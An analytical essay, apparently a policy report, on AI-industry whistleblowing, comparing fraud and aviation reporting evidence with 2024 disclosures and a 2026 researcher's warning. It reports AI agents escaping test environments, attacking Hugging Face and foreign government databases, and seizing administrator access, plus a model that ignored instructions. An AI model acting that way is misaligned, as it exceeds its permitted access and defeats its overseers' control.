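In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Of the cases that the companies' own management didn't reveal, employees exposed 17%, more than the press (13%), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%).

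The study also found signs that money mattered. In health care, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, and employees there exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Part of the gap may have another cause, such as ordinary staff being able to recognise false bills easily. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed after exposing the fraud. The sample contains only uncovered frauds, so it cannot show how many employees knew about a fraud and said nothing.

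The best causal evidence comes from Philip Berger and Heemin Lee's *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Congress created the SEC's reward programme for all listed companies at once in 2010, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. But employees of some companies could already earn rewards under state laws, because state pension funds owned shares in those companies, so the new programme changed less for them. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at companies where rewards were new, compared with companies where employees could already earn them.

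Comparing changes over time removes the effect of any lasting differences between the two groups. The result still depends on the assumption that fraud would otherwise have followed the same trend in both, and many other reforms were introduced in the years after the financial crisis. Nobody can observe undetected fraud, either. Even so, the study supports the view that rewards deter some wrongdoing, which neither of the other two studies can establish.

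### How far the comparison with AI holds

An independent recipient is probably the easiest feature to copy. NASA already runs a similar system for railways, and organisations in health care, firefighting and cybersecurity have built their own. An AI version would need an operator with no role in enforcement and analysts who understand model testing. It could start before a full set of safety rules exists.

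This kind of reporting would suit near misses best. When OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet without permission in May 2026, the incident resembled the narrow escape that preceded the TWA crash. Other developers could have checked their own test environments if they had received a description of the incident with the company's name removed. Anthropic, for example, disclosed similar incidents in its own testing only after OpenAI had announced the attack on Hugging Face.

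Many warnings about AI, however, are forecasts. A pilot can report that two aircraft nearly collided, and an accountant can point to a false entry, but a researcher who believes that nobody will be able to control a much more capable model has no comparable event to report. An analyst could pass on the researcher's warning but could not easily confirm it, and a court would struggle to decide whether it was reasonable.

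The shortage of agreed standards in AI makes this harder. The TWA crew descended below a published minimum altitude, so anyone could see what had gone wrong. AI companies largely write their own safety frameworks, and a test that one company requires may not exist at another. Even where standards exist, a danger may not violate them. After the first MAX crash, a draft FAA review seen by the House committee's staff found that Boeing had complied with the rules on MCAS. A law that protects only reports of violations might therefore not have covered the engineers' 2016 concerns. This is a strong argument for protecting reports of danger as well.

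The NRC kept Millstone's reactors shut down until staff felt safe to speak, but no American regulator can do the same with a frontier model. The EU's AI Office is closer to a dedicated regulator, but most countries have nothing similar. The federal reviews of powerful models that the US president ordered in June 2026 could include a similar condition if the government had the authority to delay a release over it.

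Immunity would also have to work differently for AI. Pilots value the FAA's leniency because the FAA can suspend their certificates, but AI engineers need no licence and mainly fear their employers. AI companies, however, might want leniency from a regulator. A government could promise not to fine developers for near misses they report promptly, while keeping the FAA's exceptions for accidents and deliberate violations. Under that rule, OpenAI might have earned leniency for what it saw in May by reporting it promptly, but not for the attack on Hugging Face in July.

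Anonymity is harder to protect in a small field. In February 2026, pilots at airlines and air taxi firms sent ASRS 4,695 reports, so a description without names could have come from many people. At an AI company, perhaps four people would know that a particular test had gone wrong. The operator of an AI reporting system could wait and combine reports from several developers, but the warning would then arrive later and with less detail. An AI employee whose employer identified her would also have fewer places to look for another job than most employees in the fraud study.

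AI reports may also contain valuable secrets. NASA can put its reports in a public database because a report of a pilot's mistake on the approach to Dulles is worth little to a rival airline. A useful account of a dangerous model could reveal how the company built it or help someone misuse it. An AI reporting system would have to restrict many reports to officials and safety staff at other developers. After the LaGuardia collision, journalists were able to find out what insiders had reported beforehand, and these restrictions would make that harder for outsiders to do after an AI accident.

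Rewards could compensate for some of the career risk, but they depend on large penalties. At the SEC's rates, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53, which is less than the median annual pay of an engineer at Anthropic. New York City's proposal would usually pay far less. A reward programme for AI would probably need fines that rise with a company's revenue to have much effect on people with so much to lose.

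## What the disclosures changed, before and after July 2026

In 2024, employees' disclosures led OpenAI to change its contracts within a week. The disclosures had no visible effect on public worry about AI, and no federal law had followed by December 2026. Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 drew a much larger reaction, including from members of Congress who had seldom spoken about AI. But he posted it seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and much of what followed would probably have happened without his warning.

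### Measures of attention

Attention to safety needs several measures because it shows up differently in different groups. Polls and counts of how many people saw a story measure the public's attention, while letters, hearings and bills measure lawmakers'. Company leaders show their priorities through contracts, policies and decisions to delay work, and staff show theirs through what they are willing to say under their own names.

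View counts are the measure of attention that changes fastest after a disclosure. Coxon's thread on X had nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. By 13 September it had 169 million, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). That was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024, which implies about 6 million views for Leike. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so these totals include repeat views and people who scrolled past. The ratio is more useful than either total because both counts have this flaw.

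The people who spoke out in 2024 had access to the national press. TIME covered the "Right to Warn" letter on the day it appeared (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*).

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could end the human race. In April 2023, it surveyed 20,810 people and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). A smaller YouGov survey that November put the share at 43%. MarketingProfs reported that it had dropped to 36% by the start of December 2024. YouGov then recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

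Public concern fell by seven points between the polls of November 2023 and December 2024. The scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, the "Right to Warn" letter and William Saunders's Senate testimony all came in that period. They probably did not cause the fall, but any worry they caused among the wider public had faded by the end of 2024.

### Responses to the disclosures of 2024

Companies and legislators responded at very different speeds. The table lists the main responses and the strength of the evidence that a disclosure led to each.

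| Disclosure | Response | Delay | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox's article on OpenAI's exit agreements, 17 May 2024 | OpenAI drops most non-disparagement terms, 23 May 2024 | 6 days | Strong: OpenAI had already noticed the problem but acted only after the article |
| The same article | Anthropic starts removing similar terms, 1 June 2024 | 15 days | Timing only |
| "Right to Warn" letter, 4 June 2024 | OpenAI publishes a whistleblower policy, October 2024 | 4 months | Moderate: members of Congress had also pressed OpenAI |
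| The same letter | Anthropic publishes part of its policy, December 2025 | 18 months | Weak: a California law and a public campaign came shortly before |
| Complaint to the SEC, 1 July 2024 | No public enforcement | 29 months so far | No response to link |
| The 2024 disclosures together | California's SB 53, signed 29 September 2025 | 16 months | Moderate: legislators were already working on AI safety |
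| The 2024 disclosures together | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced 15 May 2025 | 12 months to a bill; no law after 30 months | Strong for the bill's introduction |

Changes took longer when more people had to agree to them. OpenAI's leaders could withdraw a contract clause on their own. SB 53 needed approval from both houses of the California legislature and from a governor who had vetoed its predecessor, and most federal bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

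The fastest responses also required the least change from the companies. OpenAI gave up a threat it said it had never carried out, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to delay a model. Of the responses, only SB 53 changed what companies must do about safety itself, by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. Employees' disclosures were one of several influences on that law, since California's legislature was already considering SB 1047 before Vox published its article.

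Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is more impressed by public pressure, and calls what employees, journalists and advocates have achieved "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort that has gone into it. He thinks companies give way because many people inside them want to do the right thing, and because leaders fear that staff who come to see the company as the villain will leave. OpenAI's quick retreat in May 2024 fits this explanation well, because its employees were angry and competitors would gladly have hired them.

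Wiblin is campaigning for more such pressure, so he has reason to emphasize its successes, though his own recent example is mixed. In autumn 2026, a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been promoting became public. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary personally took a detailed case to one federal court, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden many state laws. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws, but Wiblin thinks the changes it has described would still leave states unable to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic had been showing the draft to outsiders, so the leak may not have come from an employee.

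### The reaction to Coxon's warning

Coxon said that companies were racing ahead without adequate safeguards, much as Leike, Saunders and the "Right to Warn" signatories had two years earlier. The circumstances and the reaction were very different this time.

| | Warnings of 2024 | Coxon's warning of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Views on X | About 6 million for Leike | 169 million in five days |
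| Support from current staff | Current OpenAI employees signed the June letter anonymously | Team leaders at Anthropic and researchers at OpenAI posted under their own names |
| Next letter from senators | Nine weeks after Leike's resignation, about safety and employment terms | The next day, about the July attack |
| Next Senate hearing | Four months after Leike's resignation, with Saunders as a witness | Three weeks later, about the July attack |
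| Earlier attack by a company's own AI agents | None publicly known | Hugging Face |
| Federal law | None | None by early December |

Within two days, lawmakers from both parties had called for new rules. Rozen, reporting for Reuters, judged the reaction broader than after earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, because it included people who do not often engage forcefully in AI debates. Democrats led the calls, including Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates federal spending, and the possible presidential candidates Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. A smaller number of Republicans joined them, including Representative Anna Paulina Luna, who asked the Speaker of the House to convene a special session on AI. These names support Rozen's comparison, though it is a reporter's judgement and not based on a count.

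Some lawmakers cited the warning. Senator Ted Cruz said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning", according to International Business Times. Representative Ted Lieu called it "exhibit number 739" for his bill requiring a "kill switch" in powerful AI systems. His remark also shows the limits of this evidence, since he plainly supported the bill already and Coxon gave him a good occasion to promote it. Representative Lori Trahan, who had a broader AI bill, mentioned resigning researchers and escaping models in the same sentence.

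It is harder to show that Coxon caused any particular bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported for Semafor that Coxon's warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and that Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Thune was already working on the bill in July, as Rozen notes, well before Coxon resigned. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), it also built on a similar bill that Thune and Klobuchar had taken through committee in the previous Congress. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited the Semafor report but went further, writing that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. That is probably wrong, though Coxon may have made the sponsors hurry.

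The publicity also helped other proposals. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, wrote that the warnings had "breathed new life" into existing bipartisan efforts, and counted several new ones in the week that followed, including a House caucus for small AI businesses that planned to work on federal rules. But when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to have the government assess advanced AI, they cited the "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and systems.

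Sam Altman also responded, telling OpenAI's staff that week that the company might slow its development, perhaps together with competitors, according to The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a post, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes the post as an argument for slowing down, while paddo calls it a plan to keep building. It could be both, since a company can favour a coordinated slowdown and keep building until competitors agree to one.

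These statements were less of a change than they seemed. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (CNN) that Altman had said in a late-July podcast interview that companies might have to pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic had both welcomed the employees' letter calling for tools to do so.

### The July attack and other explanations

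Members of Congress were already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic before Coxon resigned. On 10 August, 29 lawmakers demanded that OpenAI explain how its agents had escaped, and said Congress should hold hearings (Reuters, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar led a similar demand to Anthropic the same day (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, 2026). The lawmakers were responding to the companies' own disclosures about their agents. On 2 September, six days before Coxon's thread, Casar wrote to Anthropic again because he considered its answers insufficient.

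Employees had also reacted to the attack. More than 1,000 of them signed the letter on pacing AI development within about a week of OpenAI's announcement. Before July, in a conversation published by the online magazine The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs had said he worried that it would take a crisis to make AI risk more salient to the public. The Hugging Face attack was probably milder than the crisis he had in mind, but it made an abstract danger concrete.

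However, the attack alone does not seem to explain the September reaction. If it did, interest should have peaked in late July or August, but several lawmakers who had not been prominent in the debate spoke up within two days of Coxon's thread. It seems most likely that the attack made Coxon's fears easier to believe, and that he told people who had paid little attention to a hack of an AI platform why they should care about it.

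Greater AI capability is a more general explanation. When OpenAI asked Congress for national safety rules the day after Coxon's thread, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, cited "a new chapter in AI capabilities" and the company's own research, not warnings by staff. Public opinion had also been turning against AI for some time. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. According to YouGov, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. None of the major disclosures happened in the first half of 2025, so something else was driving at least part of this trend. Worry about jobs may be one cause, because CBS News found in September 2026 that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways.

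The attack is hard to separate from capability, because agents with the skills of 2024 could not have carried it out. But capability explains the September timing poorly, because no new model appeared on 8 September that could account for such a sudden reaction.

Social media amplified the warning. Coxon wrote seven short, blunt posts and spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and celebrities such as the singer Sheryl Crow spread the message further. But wide reach partly results from existing interest, as well as creating more of it. People share a post about dangerous AI more readily if they have just read about AI agents hacking a company. Leike was more senior than Coxon and used the same platform, yet his resignation drew a small fraction of the views.

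### What the polls of September 2026 show

Several polling firms questioned people in the weeks after Coxon resigned, and their results sound dramatic:

- In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported.
- In a poll released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
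- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

None of these figures shows a change, because each question differed from YouGov's earlier one. The Politico total, for example, includes 26% who saw only a moderate risk. Polls that repeated the same question suggest that opinion changed much less than the headlines implied. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but with 1,277 respondents, chance alone could produce a three-point difference. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, "little changed"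 from March, before both the attack and the resignation.

Liberals do seem to have become more worried about AI over the longer term. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while it stayed about the same among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%. Many things could have caused the change over three years, and President Trump's enthusiasm for AI may partly explain the difference between the groups.

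The most direct evidence that warnings affected the public is an Opinium poll in Britain. Almost one in four people said that stark warnings about AI had made them use it less or stop, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. But people are poor judges of why they change their habits and may exaggerate the change, so records of actual use would be more convincing.

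Answers about policy also depend heavily on wording. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause in developing more advanced models. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate choice, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and most wanted to slow it down. Lawmakers can infer that most voters want more caution, but not that they agree on a particular law.

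### Whether staff had become freer to speak

By September 2026, it had been two years since OpenAI and Anthropic routinely made departing staff promise not to criticise them. This change may be the 2024 disclosures' most important contribution to the later reaction. Coxon's thread would have been easier to dismiss if nobody still at Anthropic had agreed with him. OpenAI staff joined in too. On 10 September, Mikita Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. That day, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind published warnings.

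People wondered at the time why staff were speaking so freely. AFP quotes a reply from Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, who said on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This is useful first-hand evidence that one critical employee felt free to speak, but it proves little about OpenAI as a whole, because colleagues who felt less free would have had no reason to announce it. About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed him, along with Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whose posts AFP also quotes. OpenAI gave reasons other than their speaking out, so the dismissals don't prove Korbak wrong, but they make his remark a poor guide to whether employees still felt free to speak by October.

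Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that until the week of their dismissal, staff could raise concerns and disagree openly. They had reason to emphasise the contrast, because they were accusing OpenAI of abandoning its old norms. But people in a bitter dispute with a former employer do not usually praise how it used to treat critics, which makes this part of their account more believable.

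The number of people willing to sign letters is a rougher but broader measure. Four current OpenAI employees signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, all anonymously. In July 2026, 394 signed the letter on pacing AI development. The later letter was much safer to sign, which explains part of the difference. It called on the US government to support an international effort, OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development, and the company's chief scientist signed it. The earlier letter asked companies to tolerate the publication of their confidential information. A fair comparison would need letters with similar demands at both dates.

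### From attention to oversight

Advocates soon used the warnings to argue for outside evaluation. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the organisations, published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories gave that summer's incidents with AI agents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" as their two reasons for acting. The letter is the clearest document that names insiders' disclosures as a reason for new oversight. Three of the five individuals, including Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at frontier AI companies.

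They asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards, to require independent evaluations of models before companies use them internally or release them, and to preserve the states' power to go further. They argued that voluntary transparency showed only what the companies allowed. Saunders had asked the Senate for mandatory outside testing two years earlier, when far fewer organisations were calling for it.

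The letter's signatories listed whistleblower protection with other measures that "deserve Congress's attention", not among their minimum demands. They may have judged that safety standards were more urgent, or that a short list had a better chance of success. But the choice shows that insiders' warnings can increase support for regulating AI without doing much to protect insiders who speak out later.

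The formal hearing on the attack took place on 30 September, when a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley met to discuss "rogue AI". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the expert witness was Chris Painter, the president of METR. Painter told senators that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He wanted companies and the government to publish more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. His testimony drew on METR's access to the companies, whereas Saunders had relied more on his memories of a former job.

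The hearing ended without agreement on what to do. Hawley wanted developers to pay for any harm their products caused, while Andy Kim of New Jersey warned that voluntary measures could not protect critical infrastructure. Outside the hearing, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax. The House left for a six-week recess without acting.

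The White House obtained a voluntary pledge from executives at Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to build adequate safeguards. Trump called the pledge "morally binding". Blumenthal objected that a company could decide to stop being morally bound. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, opened a broad investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by AFP. The investigation may matter more than the pledge, because the commission can demand documents.

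Attention often produced only partial answers when the people asking questions could not compel a reply. Rep. Greg Casar, who belonged to the minority party in the House, had no such power. In his letter of 2 September, he complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). One of these was how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside the environment it was supposed to stay in.

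### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. The company then told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's suit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. This is one of the most important facts to emerge since the attack, and it came from a legal demand, not from a whistleblower.

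Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. His lawyers argue that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests and failed to follow its internal policies. They describe further attacks by OpenAI's agents, including attacks on foreign government databases that held health information and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. The state wants penalties and a court order to make OpenAI fix the problem. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and says it is strengthening its controls and isolating its test environments better.

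The complaint also quotes "current and former employees of OpenAI" on the danger of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. The quotation is almost identical to a sentence by Paul Christiano, reported in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and published his statement in September, the day after he joined its nonprofit board. Other employees may have adopted the same wording. Either way, the state's lawyers used a public judgement about future risk to show that the issue is urgent, and it does little to prove what OpenAI did before the attack.

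Insiders could still be valuable in this case. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. To prove that the company ignored signs of an escape or broke its own policies, the state will need internal records or people who were there. The on-call staff who examined an alert in June would know more about this than Coxon. Bonta's office has appealed for people with relevant information, which suggests that it does not yet have everything it needs.

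### Attention and risk

None of these measures shows whether AI became safer. A thread can get 169 million views without any company changing its test environments. Coxon did not identify a faulty safeguard to fix, so a company that took him seriously could only slow down. He thought no company would do so alone while its competitors kept moving quickly.

Some decisions in autumn 2026 may well have reduced risk. OpenAI said it had slowed parts of its model development and paused some internal training over safety concerns. According to AFP, it also cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions. Critics inside the company had wanted it to hold back models like that, but OpenAI attributed the decision to the model's behaviour, and nothing public connects it to a disclosure. An internal objection could have contributed without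 becoming public, and that possibility makes it hard in general to judge what employees achieve.

OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors come closest to showing that attention led to a practical safeguard. Altman promised evaluators more access on 12 September, four days after Coxon's thread, when OpenAI was also under pressure over the attack. The contracts followed in November, and Apollo Research has since criticised their limits on access. The contracts' effect on risk will depend on whether the assessors find problems and whether OpenAI then changes its models or delays a launch.

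The most useful evidence would be a record of how often companies lose control of their agents, how serious each case is and how quickly someone notices. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 is a start, but without dates and details for each incident, outsiders can't tell whether such failures became rarer after July or whether OpenAI became better at finding them.
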